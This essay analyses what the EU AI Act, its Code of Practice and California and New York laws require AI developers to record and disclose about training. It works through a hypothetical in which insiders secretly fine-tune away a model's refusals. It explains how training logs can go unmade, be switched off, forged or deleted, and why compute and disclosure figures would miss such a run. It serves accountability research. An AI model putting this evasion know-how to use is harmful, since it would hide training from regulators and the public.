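# Legal Duties on AI Developers to Keep and Disclose Records of Training

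## What are training records, and how can they be falsified?

Training records are the data and documents that show how a developer made an AI model: what material went into it, which code the developer ran, on which machines, and who ordered the work. Engineers kept these records long before any law required them, because a team needs to know what changed between two versions of a model to fix the worse one. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now each require certain developers to document, keep or report information about their models, though the requirements differ considerably.

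All such duties have the same weakness, which is that the developer writes the records, stores them, and usually decides who may read them. A company that wanted to hide part of its training would therefore start with most of the advantages. How much a law can change that depends on which records it covers. "Training records" here means both run logs, which the developer's own systems make during a training run, and compiled documentation, which is a description of the model that staff write later from run logs and other sources.

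### What a training run leaves behind

A model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to turn an input into an output. A training run is one execution of the computation that creates or changes those weights. An engineer writes a configuration that names the code, the data, the starting weights and the hyperparameters (settings such as how large a correction to make at each step). The engineer then submits it to a job scheduler, the program that allocates a cluster's machines. At each step, the machines take a batch of data, measure how badly the model does on it, work out how much each weight contributed to the error, and shift the weights slightly. The weights after the last step are the new model.

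Training one released model takes many runs. Pretraining, the long first stage, gives the model its general knowledge. Shorter fine-tuning runs then shape how it responds, including which requests it refuses. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an unusually open family of models, reports that training one of them took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs). About 47 days went to pretraining and its extensions, and 9 to everything after. The team ran each later stage several times with different settings. One of these runs used 64 GPUs for at most 18 hours, or 48 GPU-days, about a tenth of one percent of the roughly 40,000 GPU-days used for the main pretraining phase. A short fine-tuning run could therefore be hard to find in a year's computing.

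The scheduler's entry is usually the earliest trace of a training run. Slurm, an open-source scheduler common on large clusters, can record each job's name, the user who submitted it, the machines it ran on, its start and end times, and its exit status, in a text file or a database. Much of this depends on configuration, and the permitted settings for gathering accounting data include "none". By default, Slurm's reporting command shows ordinary users only their own jobs, while the administrator can see everyone's.

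Training records also include the information needed to repeat a run: a data manifest (a list of the datasets or files used), the exact version of the code, and the hyperparameters. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) explains that engineers typically keep these in experiment trackers, programs that also store measurements of the model's progress. These trackers serve developers' needs and often omit who approved a change and why.

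Checkpoints, the largest training records, are snapshots that the training program saves at intervals so that a crash does not erase weeks of work. In *LoopTitan* (2026), a study of a small experimental design, a checkpoint holds the model, the optimizer's internal state, the random-number state of every process and the position in the data. The researchers stopped a run after four steps, resumed it for four more, and got exactly the weights that eight uninterrupted steps had produced. Someone who has two such checkpoints, with the code and the data used between them, can therefore rerun that stretch of training and check whether it leads from the first checkpoint to the second.

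Security and finance departments hold the remaining traces. Weight-access logs show who opened or copied a model's weights. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in its February 2026 risk report that a second employee must approve requests for access to weights, and that it aggregates its security logs and scans them for anomalies. Compute bills show how many processor-hours somebody paid for, but not what the processors computed. If the developer rents its machines, the cloud company has its own copy of the bill, which makes it one of the few traces that the developer cannot quietly rewrite.

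Nobody keeps a complete record of training, which would include, for each step, the weights before and after, the gradients (the calculated corrections), the optimizer's state, the random seeds and the batch of data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) list these items in *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting models from secret modification, and concede that storing them would probably create major bottlenecks. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for verifying training, Shavit (2023) asks only for the code and hyperparameters, the sequence of data batches, and periodic snapshots of the weights. One of the fullest public records is of an earlier model family, for which *OLMo* (2024) lists more than 500 checkpoints per model, the complete logged metrics, and tools that show which data the model saw at each step. Commercial developers publish nothing comparable, and their internal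 records may also be disorganized. Ojewale and colleagues describe records spread over trackers, configuration files and email threads, and some that nobody captured.

### A second run inside the company

Suppose a developer releases a model and documents it fully and honestly. Some weeks later, a few people inside the company start another training run from the released weights. The run takes a few hours and removes the model's refusals, so the new version helps with requests the public version declines. They keep the new version for their own use and tell no one.

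The run is technically easy. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on very few harmful examples was enough to collapse refusals in several small open models. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that an additional training stage brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while the model kept its measured abilities. Such a run can also be legitimate. Anthropic wrote in its February report that it makes a reduced-refusal variant of each production model it tests, mainly to measure what a thief or a determined misuser could get out of the model. The company described the variant and published a short assessment of its behaviour. The run in the example could look identical in the scheduler but differ in who uses the result, for what purpose, and who else knows about it.

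Outsiders have reason to want a record of any obedient model without refusals, because whoever controls one gains power that nobody else can see. People planning serious crimes have usually needed help from others, who could refuse or tell someone. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check, since leaders could replace human staff with systems loyal only to them. Its summary lists exclusive access to such capabilities by a few people as a separate risk factor, and counts the leaders of AI projects among the most likely plotters. The argument concerns systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, but less capable systems would be enough for milder versions of the threat. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a chief executive who subverts a company's most capable model and uses it to automate influence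 operations. They point out that ordinary controls might not stop this, because senior leaders can often override security measures, pass off unusual access as business need, and influence internal reviews. Requiring a second employee to approve access works well against a lone engineer, but less well against someone who can give orders to both employees. Anthropic says its main security standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, whom it defines as people who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights.

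### Three layers, and who controls them

Information about a model reaches the outside world through three layers, losing detail along the way. The bottom layer is the run logs, which engineers and system administrators control in practice because they choose what the systems record and hold the passwords. The middle layer is compiled documentation, which legal, policy or compliance staff typically assemble from what the engineers supply. The top layer is public statements, such as a model card (a short published description of a model), a safety report or a blog post. Executives make the final decisions about what these say.

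One developer has made a similar distinction for its own release. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) separates the published weights and papers, the released training code, and the internal logs, checkpoints and session records, which show how the team produced its models "at a level finer than the code can express". Outsiders can use the model with the published material, and those with enough hardware can train a similar one with the code, but they need the internal records to establish what actually happened in training.

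The distinction matters for law because statutes tend to address the upper layers. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI*, for instance, requires a description of the training process, the data and the computing resources. That description is compiled documentation, so a developer can satisfy this kind of requirement without providing raw logs. Even a candid public statement might not expose the run in the example. Anthropic's February report includes an inventory of its models, including internal ones, but it groups them into categories and does not list each one, so a single extra variant would not be identifiable among the "internal models".

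### Keeping, handing over and inspecting

Laws can apply to these layers in three ways. A retention duty requires the developer to keep a record for a stated time. A disclosure duty requires it to give a record to a regulator, a customer or the public. An inspection power lets a regulator demand records or examine models and systems itself. People often call all three "transparency", but a legislature can enact any one of them alone.

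The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance with the AI Act, treats keeping records and disclosing them separately. Signatories keep old versions of their model documentation until ten years after the model first became available in the EU. They hand over parts of it when requested by the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models. The Code only encourages signatories to consider disclosing documentation to the public. A company can therefore comply fully by keeping a document for ten years, even if no one outside the company ever reads it.

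Other combinations of duties also leave gaps. If a company must disclose information about training but need not keep the records, it can publish a summary that no one can check a year later. If officials can inspect records but the company need not keep them, they may demand a log that the company has already lawfully deleted. A request made without the power to inspect depends on the company's goodwill. For example, in 2026 the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic a second time about security incidents during tests of its models, and listed questions that the company had not fully answered. One was which models and what period were covered by the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic had reviewed.

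Disclosure can also be confidential. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that developers write a risk report whenever they deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and that they report signs of insider threats mainly to regulators, in confidence. Such a duty would be more likely than a public model card to reveal a hidden training run, but only if someone inside the company classed the resulting variant as riskier and reported it.

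### Five ways a record can fail

The simplest failure is that **nobody logs the run**. The people in the example could use machines outside the normal scheduler or start the job without the experiment tracker. They would not have to falsify anything. The public model's documentation would still be accurate because it describes a different run.

**Somebody can also switch logging off for a time.** An incident at Anthropic shows that this can happen without any intent to deceive, though the records involved covered the use of models, not their training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a setting meant for internal use disabled the company's biological-weapons filters on its human-feedback platforms for eleven months, along with the logging of flagged traffic. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic could still reconstruct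 what had happened because the raw transcripts survived elsewhere, and when it searched them afterwards it found no clearly concerning misuse. Without those transcripts, there would have been only a gap in the records, and nobody could have told from the gap alone whether it was accidental or deliberate.

Someone can falsify a training record by altering an entry, for example by renaming the job "evaluation test" or putting another user's name on it. With more effort, they can invent the whole record. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) notes that a fake training transcript is generally "not hard" to create. The crudest method it gives is to claim that the run started from the model's final weights, so that the transcript ends with the correct weights. Researchers have tried to catch forgeries by rerunning parts of a log and comparing the results with the saved checkpoints,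 a method called Proof-of-Learning. *SciCheck* (2026), which presents a newer verification system, cites later studies in which an adversary built logs that passed the Proof-of-Learning check with fewer resources than honest training requires.

Somebody can delete an entry, and here good security practice conflicts with good record-keeping. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *AI-enabled coups* suggested that laboratories make refusal-free models case by case for tests and delete the weights afterwards. That would leave fewer dangerous models in existence, but it would also make the log the main evidence that a given model had ever existed.

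Finally, **the compiled document can misdescribe the log even when the log is accurate**, because staff may lie or may not know the facts. Anthropic's February report rated the chemical and biological weapons risk from its models as very low while the filters on the human-feedback platforms were still off. In August, The Next Web recounts, the company acknowledged that the report had not considered those platforms and raised the earlier rating to low.

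What each kind of duty could do about these failures, in principle and on the generous assumption that it covers the right layer, looks like this:

| Failure | Retention duty | Disclosure duty | Inspection power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody logs the run | No help, unless the law also requires the developer to create a log | Helps if the developer must report every run, since omission is then a breach | Can find the run through bills, storage or leftover checkpoints |
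| Somebody switches logging off | Makes the gap a breach only if the law requires continuous logging | Helps if the developer must report gaps | Can find the gap by comparing different traces |
| Somebody alters an entry | Makes the change a breach but does not reveal it | Helps if the regulator received a copy before the change | Can compare the entry with backups and checkpoints |
| Somebody deletes an entry | Forbids it directly | Helps if the regulator already has a copy | Can notice the loss if another trace points to it |
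| The document misdescribes the log | Preserves the log that would expose the error | Makes the developer answerable for a false statement | Can compare the document with the log |

Retention duties are weaker than the table suggests, because they mostly bind people who already have a record and mean to keep it accurate. The wording can narrow them further. Signatories of the EU Code promise to protect their documentation from "unintended alterations". That plausibly covers a disk failure, and perhaps a rogue employee, but it doesn't seem to cover changes that the company's own leadership intends. Inspection reaches furthest down the table, but in nearly every row it works by comparing records, so inspectors need a second record that the people hiding the run did not control. This could be a cloud company's invoice, a copy the regulator already holds, or a tamper-evident log, which lets an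 outsider detect changed or missing entries.

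## What must developers document under the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice?

The EU AI Act requires developers to write a detailed account of how they trained a model, but not to keep the run logs that would let someone else check the account. These duties apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. A provider is the company that develops a model and first makes it available in the EU. Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications). The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers both sets of duties.

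### The technical documentation

Article 53(1) places four duties on model providers, according to the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Under point (a), providers must keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing process, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Point (b) requires them to give a shorter set of information to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems. Point (c) requires a copyright policy, and point (d) requires a public summary of the training content. Openly licensed models without systemic risk are exempt from points (a) and (b).

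Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. Much of it has little to do with training: the model's intended tasks, its release date, its architecture and number of parameters (another word for its weights), its licence. The items on training are these:

- the design of the training process, including the methods, the main choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the training optimises for;
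- the data used for training, testing and validation, including its type and provenance, the number of data points, how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned it, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases;
- the computing resources used, the training time, and "other relevant details related to the training";
- the known or estimated energy consumption, which the provider may work out from the computing resources if it has no measurement.

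It would be a stretch to read the phrase about other relevant details as covering run logs, although the phrase is the most open-ended in the list and a lawyer at the AI Office might try. The EU AI Act introduces the whole list as a description of the model and its development, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", and a scheduler's job history is not a description in that sense.

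For models with systemic risk, a second part of the annex adds the evaluation strategies and results, the system architecture, and the measures for adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and for "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". The two annexes don't mention fine-tuning by name anywhere else. This item covers the measures for conducting fine-tuning, so a company could probably comply with a few pages on its usual method. The annex doesn't require a list of adaptations. A version with its refusals removed is arguably an adaptation that belongs in the document, but if a company left it out, a reader of the general description couldn't tell.

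*Annex XII*, which lists the information that must be given to downstream providers, requires even less detail. According to the online edition of the Act maintained by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, the annex's only items about training are the type and provenance of the data and the methods of curation. A bank that builds a chatbot on the model learns roughly what data went into it and how the provider curated that data, but not how much compute the training took or how many runs there were.

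Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, listed on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page. They must evaluate the model, including by conducting and documenting adversarial tests. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from development. They must also track, document and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. These duties produce records of tests and incidents more than records of training. Their timing also makes the hidden run in the earlier example easier to miss, because it began some weeks after release. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", although it also calls for continued risk assessment afterwards.

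### The ten-year copy

Article 53 requires providers to keep the documentation up to date but doesn't specify how long they must keep it. A company could read "up to date" as permission to overwrite last year's version. The only retention period in Articles 53 to 55 is in Article 54, and it applies to the authorised representatives of non-EU providers, not to the providers themselves.

Under that article, a provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the Annex XI documentation and met its other duties. It keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model is placed on the market, and supplies it to the AI Office on a reasoned request. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaching the Act, it must end its mandate and immediately tell the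 AI Office why.

The representative's copy is the nearest thing in the Act to a second record outside the provider's own files. If a provider rewrote its documentation three years later, it would also have to replace that copy, or a comparison of the two could reveal the change. Friedl (2025), in an article from the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that the representative's checks can require access to a wide range of internal documents, so in principle the representative could be a fairly well-informed witness.

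The rule may achieve less in practice. Article 54 does not require the representative to be independent, so a subsidiary of the provider could presumably serve. The rule also does not apply to companies established in the EU. Mistral AI, which is French, needs no representative, so Articles 53 to 55 set no retention period for its documentation. Finally, the representative keeps for ten years a copy of documentation that the provider compiled, so if the provider described the training inaccurately, the copy will be inaccurate too.

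### Why Article 12 does not fill the gap

Article 12 of the Act, headed "Record-keeping", requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used for biometric identification or for screening job applicants, to allow the automatic recording of events "over the lifetime of the system". In context, "lifetime" does not seem to include training, though the word alone might suggest that it does.

The rest of the article, however, suggests that the logging duty does not extend to training. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page says the logs are meant to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to help the provider monitor it after sale, and to help its users monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, the system must at least record when each use began and ended, the database it checked people against, the input that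 led to a match, and who verified the result. All of these records concern the use of a finished system. A retraining run might count as a substantial modification, but a log that helps to identify modifications would not necessarily record how engineers produced the weights.

Industry practice follows the same reading. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026), a paper on logging in human–AI workflows, lists inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors as what current approaches typically capture. Only the model version relates to training. It could provide a useful clue by showing that an unfamiliar version answered a question, but it would not show where that version came from.

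The article's rule on automatic logs will apply from December 2027 to some high-risk systems and from August 2028 to others. The EU's legislators could have written a similar rule for general-purpose models, but the part of the Act on those models has none.

### The public summary

Article 53 requires developers to make one part of a model's documentation public, the summary of training content. The summary is mainly for copyright holders and others with legal interests in the data, and it follows the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template covers data from every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, and also applies to openly licensed models.

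A provider states whether the amount of text is under 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. It names each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind. It lists the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, by volume of content. For data commercially licensed from rightsholders, it need only disclose that it has such licences and what type of content they cover. It names other private datasets only if their use is already publicly known, and it need not disclose the proportions in which it mixed its sources.

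These choices protect trade secrets but make the summary a poor tool for detecting anything. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens falls in the top band both before and after fine-tuning on another billion. If a provider further trains a model already on the market on data that changes the summary, it updates the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The AI Office may check whether a provider has completed the template properly, but it will not check work by work whether particular content was in the training data.

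Under the section on synthetic data, a provider that trained a model on text written by another AI model must give information about that other model, even if it is one of the provider's own and has never been on the market. If the people running a secret variant used it to write training data for the next public model, the public summary of the new model would have to mention the variant, at least in general terms. The summary would not have to mention a variant used only to answer its owners' questions.

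### What the Code's form asks for

Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Following the Code helps a company show compliance, but the European Union's text says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

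The Transparency chapter turns the general part of Annex XI into a form with fixed rows. Companies may use another format if it contains the same information. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks each row for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers, and the AI Office gets the most precise version:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|
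| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Training time | Calendar days and processor-days, to one significant figure | One of four ranges, from under a month to over six months |
| Number of data points | Two significant figures | One significant figure |
| Energy | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | The same |
| Training process | About 400 words | The same |
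| Reasons for the main design choices | About 200 words | The same |
| How the company obtained and selected the data | About 300 words | The same |

Four hundred words is about a page, for a process that may have taken months and involved hundreds of runs. The Form's example of a suitable answer covers pretraining in two sentences and all later training in one. This is a reasonable introduction for an official who has never seen the model, but it gives an investigator very little to compare with other evidence.

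In the rows that identify the model, the company lists only the names of the publicly available versions that the document covers, not internal variants. If the model is modified from another, the company names the earlier model only if that model was previously on the market. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had a broader row for any general-purpose models on which the new one builds.

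Another row covers evidence of authenticity. A company that distributes its model as files can enter a secure hash, a short string computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. This ties the document to one exact set of weights. A company that offers its model only as an online service, as is the case for most of the best-known commercial models, can enter a web address instead, but the weights behind that address can change while the address stays the same.

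### Why the compute figure cannot reveal the hidden run

The figure for training compute looks like the most useful entry on the Form for an auditor. It is a number, it covers all of training, and the company could in principle recompute it from its logs.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of its training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 reflects what happens in training for each token. Each parameter takes part in about two operations (one multiplication and one addition) when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out the correction. That gives:

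C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The model is well above the threshold for systemic risk, and the company enters 3.6 × 10^25 on the Form.

Now add the hidden run. Assume that the insiders fine-tune the released weights on a billion tokens, which is far more than they would need:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^9 = 2.4 × 10^21

The addition is less than 0.01% of the total. An honest company that counted it would get 3.60024 × 10^25, which rounds to the same entry as before. If the original figure was exactly 3.6 × 10^25, the insiders could do about 200 such runs before the entry rounded up to 3.7 × 10^25.

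The permitted error is even larger. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30%. For this model, that margin is about 10^25 operations, or about 4,500 times the compute used in the hidden run. Requiring developers to report more digits would not help much, because the hidden run changes the total by one part in 15,000 and estimates of training compute are nowhere near that accurate.

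The entry for training time fails to reveal the hidden run for the same reason. If each GPU performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for recent hardware, the main training takes about a million GPU-days and the hidden run about 70, which a thousand GPUs would finish in an hour and forty minutes. The Form asks for processor-days to one significant figure, which is too coarse to show a difference of 70.

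Whether the run belongs in the total is open to some argument. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) tells providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and in particular any that directly contributes to updating its parameters. That includes compute spent on fine-tuning, and even on generating non-public synthetic data that the company then discarded. But providers may leave out purely diagnostic work, such as red-teaming (adversarial testing), and compute that improved the model only through what humans learned. A company might exclude the run on the grounds that it made its refusal-free variant for red-teaming and that the variant gained no capabilities. The rule on parameter updates seems to me stronger than the exemption for diagnostic work, but nobody looking at the entry could tell which one the company had applied.

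### Old versions and "unintended alterations"

Measure 1.1 of the Code's Transparency chapter requires developers to keep old versions of their documentation for ten years, a duty that Article 53 does not impose. The ten years start when the model is placed on the market, whereas the third draft would have started them when the model was withdrawn. For a model released in September 2026 and withdrawn in September 2029, the duty therefore ends in 2036 instead of 2039. The final rule matches the period in Article 54, which may be why the drafters chose it. Oddly, a company that replaces a document in the ninth year has to keep the old one for only a year. Few models stay on sale that long, so the practical loss is probably small.

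Under Measure 1.2, which covers disclosure, signatories publish contact details for requests, and the AI Office can ask for parts of the documentation and "any additional information" it needs for its tasks. This is slightly more favourable to the regulator than the third draft, which limited requests to "strictly necessary" elements of the documentation. That phrase remains in the introduction to the Form but not in the measure. Signatories promise to provide the information "in its most up-to-date form", so an official who wants an earlier version will have to ask for it specifically.

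Measure 1.3 is the Code's only general rule on the integrity of this documentation. It requires signatories to retain the documentation as evidence of compliance, control it "for quality and integrity", and protect it from "unintended alterations". It does not mention deliberate alterations. The word "integrity" could be read to cover some of them, since in information security it usually means protection against unauthorised changes, but a change that the chief executive orders is authorised. The rule on earlier versions helps a little, because a company that openly revises a document must keep the earlier version, but it does not address a company that edits the earlier version too.

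The wording did not change between the third draft and the final version. The measure encourages signatories to follow "established protocols and technical standards", which might include digital signatures or trusted timestamps, but it doesn't require any of them. It also doesn't require signatories to deposit a copy, or even a hash of one, with anyone else.

### What the Safety and Security chapter adds

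The Transparency chapter leaves the extra documentation for models with systemic risk to Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter. The third draft's form had a row for model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning, in line with Annex XI, but the final Form does not. Measure 10.1, as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces it, requires detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations, and the safety mitigations, but does not list fine-tuning.

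The chapter still requires some of this documentation, but as a record of safety mitigations. It gives fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests as an example of a mitigation, so a company must document the training that added the refusals. Training that removes them isn't a mitigation, and the chapter has no equivalent entry for it. The duty in Annex XI still applies, since a voluntary code cannot repeal a statute, but a signatory that works through the Code measure by measure could easily never meet that duty.

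Signatories must keep the four descriptions for at least ten years after the model is placed on the market. They must also keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk assessments, but they need not hold this material in one place and "may compile it upon the AI Office's request". This spares companies much unnecessary filing, but some of what the AI Office receives will have been written after the company knew the office was interested.

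The chapter's most promising document is the Safety and Security Model Report. Signatories send it to the AI Office, without being asked, by the time they place a model on the market, although the AI Office may tolerate a short delay. It includes a high-level description of the training method and data. It also describes the versions of the model that are on the market "and/or used" and how their safeguards differ. The chapter's glossary defines use to include the signatory's own use, so on a plain reading the report should cover a version without refusals that a few executives use inside the company.

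The Code of Practice defines a model to include its most advanced versions with few or no safeguards, and requires signatories to give outside evaluators access to the "helpful-only model version, if it exists". It also lists concentration of power among the risks that signatories should consider.

The Code covers the hidden variant on paper, which the Act's annexes do not clearly do. But the variant might still never appear in a report. For its most capable models, a signatory must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its safety case no longer holds, for example after further post-training (the training that follows pretraining). The staff who write the update therefore need to know about the extra training. If the people who approve the report are the ones using the variant, leaving it out would be a breach,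 but nothing in the AI Office's files would point to the omission.

The rules on serious incidents come closer to requiring logs. Signatories document the chain of events, the model involved, the causes, and any failure or circumvention of safeguards. They keep all relevant information for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the documentation, whichever is later. According to the chapter's preamble, companies should prepare in advance because the information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they learn of an incident. The same reasoning would justify a duty to keep run logs, but the chapter applies it only to information relevant to incidents and lets each company decide what is relevant.

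Unauthorised access to weights can be an incident. The chapter defines exfiltration as the model or an unauthorised actor accessing weights in secure storage or transferring them out. If the exfiltration amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must report it within five days of learning of the model's involvement. An engineer who opened the weights without permission could fall under the definition, though someone with the power to grant that permission probably would not.

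The chapter requires signatories to set a security goal that covers insider threats, and its glossary gives "senior management" as an example of a possible source. This looks broader than the main security standard of Anthropic, a signatory, because that standard leaves out sophisticated insiders.

Signatories keep a secure internal registry of every device and location that holds unreleased weights. They encrypt the weights, raise an alert if someone copies them to an unmanaged device, limit access to the people and software that need it, and review that access at least every six months. They run background checks on staff who could access the weights, train employees to recognise insider threats, and check training data for signs of tampering. A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than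 one that anybody can download.

Most of these measures are designed to stop people from taking weights out of the company. The insiders in the example never do that. They work on managed machines with valid authorisations, so they trigger no alert, and the six-monthly review finds nothing wrong because it checks who may access the weights, not who has accessed them. Only the registry could reveal the new weights, since they have to be stored somewhere and an accurate registry would list them. But the company maintains the registry itself, the chapter doesn't say how long old entries must be kept, and no measure mentions a log of weight access or training jobs that someone could check the registry against.

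### Who signed, and what the others must do

The Commission's list has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, and European developers such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. PPC Land reported Meta's refusal to sign when the Commission published its guidelines.

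A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act and show that it does so by "alternative adequate means". xAI must do this for transparency and copyright. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects such companies to report their measures to the AI Office and explain why these are sufficient, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. The Commission also warns them to expect more requests for information and for access to their models, and says it will typically need more detail from them, including about modifications made over a model's lifecycle.

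The Code's documentation measures do not cover modifications over a model's whole lifecycle well, so a company that did not sign the Code might have to tell the AI Office more about its fine-tuning than one that did. The Commission says its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. This is a sensible reward for cooperation, but it also steers officials towards the documents the Code describes and away from records it does not mention.

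### Which layer the duties reach

Nearly all of these duties concern the middle layer, compiled documentation. This layer includes the Annex XI file, the Form, the Model Report and the descriptions under Measure 10.1. The public summary belongs to the top layer, as do the shortened Model Reports that signatories publish where necessary to deal with systemic risks.

The Act and the Code cover run logs only indirectly. The weight registry should contain some record of what a run produced. If there is an incident, investigators may need the logs, which may no longer exist. The AI Office can ask for "additional information" under Measure 1.2 of the Code, which could presumably include a scheduler's job history, but its formal powers to demand documents come from Article 91 of the Act. In each case, the company has already decided what to record and how long to keep it.

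A provider needs some logs to complete the Form honestly, since it could hardly state its compute or GPU-days without them, but it needs them only until the Form is finished. Under the wording of Articles 53 to 55 and the Code, it could complete the Form on the day of release, let the scheduler delete the job history the following month, and keep the Form for ten years.

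## What do California, New York and Illinois require?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models. All three laws focus on catastrophic risk and contain little about training. The EU AI Act requires developers to describe how they trained a model, while the state laws require them to publish their safety policies and summaries of their risk assessments. The only records that all three state laws require developers to keep are of text they have redacted from published documents.

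New York and Illinois took most of their definitions from California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's, so the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation would be outside all three state laws. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or started training a frontier model and whose corporate group had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

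### What SB 53 makes a developer publish

The main document is the frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk. As enacted, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists ten topics the framework must cover. They include how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if the model has them, when it brings in outside assessors, and how it handles the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

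One of the ten topics comes close to covering run logs. The company must describe how it secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Retraining a model changes its weights, or a copy of them, so a company might well explain here how it logs training jobs and access to weights. But the statute leaves the choice of practices to the company, which could instead write a short paragraph about encryption.

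Whatever the company writes in its framework is binding, however, because a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework violates the statute. If a developer's framework promised to log every training run that starts from a released model, switching off the logging would be illegal in California, although nothing else in SB 53 forbids it. I doubt that many company lawyers would recommend such a promise, and a developer that had made one could withdraw it by publishing an amended framework with its reasons.

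The second public document is the transparency report, due when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer must list its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under the framework. The report doesn't have to cover training data, compute, methods or the number of runs, so an official would learn less from it about how the company made the model than from the EU's 400-word description.

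The company also partly controls when a report is due, because it explains in its framework how it determines that a modification is substantial enough to need one. A version that stays inside the company needs no report, because "deploy" means making a model available to a third party.

### The quarterly summaries

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a separate, confidential summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. The developer must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing.

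This duty is the most likely to bring the hidden run to a state official's attention, but only if the company has assessed the run. The framework has to describe how the company assesses internal use, but the statute doesn't specify which internal models the company must assess or how often. If nobody tells the safety team about the variant, the quarterly filing will omit it, as the EU's Model Report might, but still accurately summarize the assessments that took place.

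The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duty further. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
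- evade the control of its developer or user.

A model that never refuses requests could plausibly help with a biological weapon, so an honest assessor would probably include it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a different danger, in which a chief executive uses such a model to run influence operations. Those operations need not kill anyone, and the executive would provide the human oversight. Unlike the EU's Code, SB 53 does not list concentration of power as a risk.

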